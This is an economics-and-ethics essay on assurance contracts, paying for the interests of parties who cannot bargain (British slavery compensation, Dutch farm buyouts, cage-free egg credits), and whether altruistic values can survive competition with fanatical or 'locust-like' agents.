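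Suppose the contract takes effect when 90% sign. People can hope to be among the other 10%, so each signs only if her signature is likely enough to decide the result. Forethought models this as a game in which everyone signs with the same probability. With 1,000 people and α = 0.01, the contract goes through about a third of the time. The same formula gives about 81% for a million people with α = 0.001, but less than 1% for 100 million people with α = 0.00001, even though a successful contract would give each of those signers 900 times what they paid. The chance that one signature decides the result can be as high as 1 in 750 with a million people, but is at most 1 in 7,500 with 100 million. In any of these groups, people who expect nobody else to sign have no reason to sign either.

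Some assurance contracts pay signers a small reward if the contract fails, but people can still hope it will succeed without them. Agents who can rewrite their own goals could also free-ride by ceasing to care about the outcome. The organiser would then leave them out of the contract, and they would get for free what they used to want. If they all did this, nobody would be left to pay.

Forethought therefore prefers a world where many people share power and governments can tax people. A tax is a Pareto improvement among those who care enough about the goal, but it leaves everyone else worse off, including people who don't care about the goal at all. Christiano says he isn't much troubled if the most selfish people lose a little. A defender of the bargaining argument should be troubled, because these people never agreed to the deal.

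Forethought also considers a stranger solution, *evidential cooperation in large worlds*. The universe may contain huge numbers of agents who make decisions in similar ways. Someone who treats her own choice as evidence of theirs can't expect to free-ride, because if she keeps her money, they probably keep theirs. This reasoning might persuade even a dictator to fund a shared goal, but only if the dictator accepts this way of making decisions.

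### Disagreement about the good

The N in the formula counts only people who want the same thing. A million people split into 500 equal groups with different ideals can make 500 separate agreements, each with Nα = 2. If they are split into 2,000 equal groups, Nα is 0.5 for each group and they all go back to spending on themselves.

People may also prefer a narrower goal. In Forethought's example, a nationalist values benefits to her nation 100 times as much as benefits to everyone. An agreement among a billion fellow nationalists is worth ten times as much to her as one among all 10 billion people. Similarly, people might agree to fund happy human lives even if other kinds of minds could get more from the same resources, and animals would gain nothing from that agreement.

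Some agreements could make things worse, as in Forethought's example of people who pool their money to punish wrongdoers too harshly. Suppose 600,000 people each pay one unit for harsh punishments, and each values every unit spent this way at 0.001 units. Another 400,000 people dislike the spending just as strongly. Each payer gains a net 599 units, and each opponent loses 600. Forethought doesn't expect such cases to dominate, because most people's values aren't directly opposed. But people who share a concern may also give others something to threaten, as Bob did when he cared about animals.

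### What governments and companies have bought

Britain's payment to slave owners is the best-known purchase on behalf of people who had been denied the power to bargain. In 1833 Parliament abolished slavery in the empire and freed more than 800,000 people. The compromise that helped secure abolition included £20 million for the owners, about £25 for each person freed (Anson and Bennett 2022, *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835–43*). The government borrowed £15 million through a group of financiers and created government stock for the rest.

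In a tweet, the British Treasury put the compensation at 40% of the national budget and boasted that living British citizens had helped pay to end the slave trade. The National Archives' *1833 abolition of slavery act and compensation claims* notes that the last of the debt was not cleared until 2015. According to AAIHS's *British Culpability in the Trading and Enslavement of Africans*, Caribbean leaders condemned the tweet as dishonest and immoral, and the Treasury deleted it.

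The money went to the people who had done the harm. The law gave nothing to the people it freed and let their former owners make them work unpaid for up to six more years. As in Coase's example of the doctor and the confectioner, whoever holds the legal right gets paid. If the law had recognised enslaved people's right to freedom from the beginning, the owners would have owed them wages.

The payment probably did not lead to much new slavery. Britain had banned the slave trade in 1807, and officials kept registers of enslaved people, so owners could not easily acquire more people to claim for. But an owner who expected compensation had a reason not to free anyone before it arrived. Digital minds would be a much harder case, because someone who could copy a suffering mind in a second could make a million of them and wait for an offer.

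The Netherlands has paid livestock farmers to close, though to protect nature reserves, not the animals. In 2023 the European Commission approved two Dutch schemes, worth about €1.5 billion in total, to buy out farms whose nitrogen pollution was damaging the reserves. Farmers who took the money had to close permanently and promise not to start the same kind of farm elsewhere in the EU.

A government that pays for less nitrogen will choose farms by their pollution and location, so it may close a fairly kind farm beside a nature reserve and leave a cruel one farther away open. Other farmers may also replace the lost meat. If the government buys out farms with 100,000 pigs and farmers elsewhere raise 70,000 more, the total falls by only 30,000, and the new pigs could live in worse conditions. As with Paul's diet, some sellers might have stopped anyway. If the government pays 100 farmers €1 million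 each and 40 of them were about to retire with nobody to take over, it spends €1.67 million for each closure it causes. Farmers who expect a better offer next year also have a reason to stay open.

Food companies can pay for better treatment of hens by buying cage-free credits. A farmer who keeps hens without cages sells the eggs on the ordinary market and sells the credits separately. A hotel chain that can't find cage-free eggs nearby can pay for hens to live outside cages somewhere else. If cage-free housing costs an extra 2 cents an egg and a credit sells for 2.5 cents, a self-interested farmer will switch.

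Credits are less likely than buyouts to encourage harm, because nobody can earn them by putting hens in cages. But a farmer who was already cage-free could sell credits without changing anything. If a third of the credits came from such farms, each egg switched from caged to cage-free production would cost buyers 3.75 cents instead of 2.5. The scheme could avoid this by accepting only new cage-free barns, though some farmers might have built them anyway. Credits that pay much more than the extra cost of cage-free production could also lead farmers to keep more hens.

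### Whether concern would survive competition

All of this requires people who care about those who cannot bargain and who still have something to spend. Christiano expects their influence to grow because selection favours patience. Suppose altruists own 1% of the world's wealth and everyone earns 5% a year on what they own. If the altruists save all their earnings while everyone else spends half, the altruists will own about 56% after 200 years. But because they give nothing away during that time, their wealth will not help the animals alive then.

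Christiano gives two reasons why patient altruists don't already dominate. Animals, including humans, mostly don't plan backwards from distant goals, so evolution gave them drives that make them multiply and gather resources without much foresight. People also pass on their values badly. Their children grow up with different values, and a charitable foundation has to hire staff whose values slowly replace its founder's. He argues that if agents could plan well and copy their values exactly, selection would no longer favour selfish agents over altruists.

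But patient people can want terrible things. In *Should we expect the future to be good*, Neil Crawford models how three groups might spread. The altruists care about the distant future and broadly share Christiano's values, the fanatics care about it but have very different values, and everyone else thinks mainly about the short term. A group's share of the population grows in proportion to its current share and to how far its growth rate exceeds the average. Crawford sets the growth rates at 1.5 for altruists, 1.8 for fanatics and 1 for everyone else. They lead to these shares:

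| Time step | Altruists | Fanatics | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 10% | 9% | 81% |
| 10 | 18% | 71% | 12% |
| 20 | 1% | 99% | 0% |

The altruists peak at about 20% between steps 8 and 9, when fanatics already make up half the population. Without the fanatics, altruists would have reached 60% by step 10.

This result depends on growth rates that Crawford chose for illustration. He calls it "rather implausible" that one fanatical group would always grow faster than the altruists, but finds it just as implausible that the altruists would always outgrow every fanatical group. Fanatics have spread fastest in times of fear and crisis, and they may seize power with few followers. Altruists may be better at cooperating, but they may hesitate to take drastic action because they worry about its consequences.

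Another version of the model is more favorable to Christiano's view. Altruists start at 5% and grow at a steady rate of 1.5, while ten fanatical groups take turns growing at 2 and grow at 0.8 the rest of the time. Some fanatical group is always growing faster than the altruists, but each averages only 0.92 over a full cycle, so the altruists can eventually outnumber them. Which version is more realistic depends on whether fanatical movements slow down after a period of fast growth, which we can't learn from the model.

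Christiano's argument also assumes that altruists can copy whatever strategy works for their rivals. In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists ways this could fail. One is that the winning strategy may itself cause suffering. In the example of the two designs for a digital worker, the cruel one produced 2 more units of wealth for its owner and left the worker 60 units worse off. An altruist who copied the cruel design would do more good than harm only if she could later do more than 30 units of good with each extra unit of wealth.

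Carlsmith worries most about "locust-like" values. Agents with these values want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. They might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner, which would be pointless for anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something else. If this made their holdings grow 1% faster each century, then after 500 centuries they would have about 145 times as much as rivals who started with the same amount.

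Two ordinary rivals in a wasteful race would both gain by agreeing to slow down. Carlsmith argues that locusts would refuse because they want the waste. This may be slightly too strong, since locusts might accept a border, as Fearon's states would, if fighting would leave them with less to consume. But they would keep their advantage in any territory the agreement didn't cover.

One reader of the talk thinks there is roughly an 80% chance that defending territory in space will be easier than attacking it, in which case careful settlers could keep what they reach first. On that view, letting the locusts compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's value on average. Carlsmith is less confident and thinks the best futures would probably require limits on competition, such as a ban on creating agents with locust-like values. He also warns that the power to enforce such limits could lead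 to tyranny or stagnation. If a few people held that power and none of them cared about animals or digital minds, those who did care might have nothing to offer them in trade.
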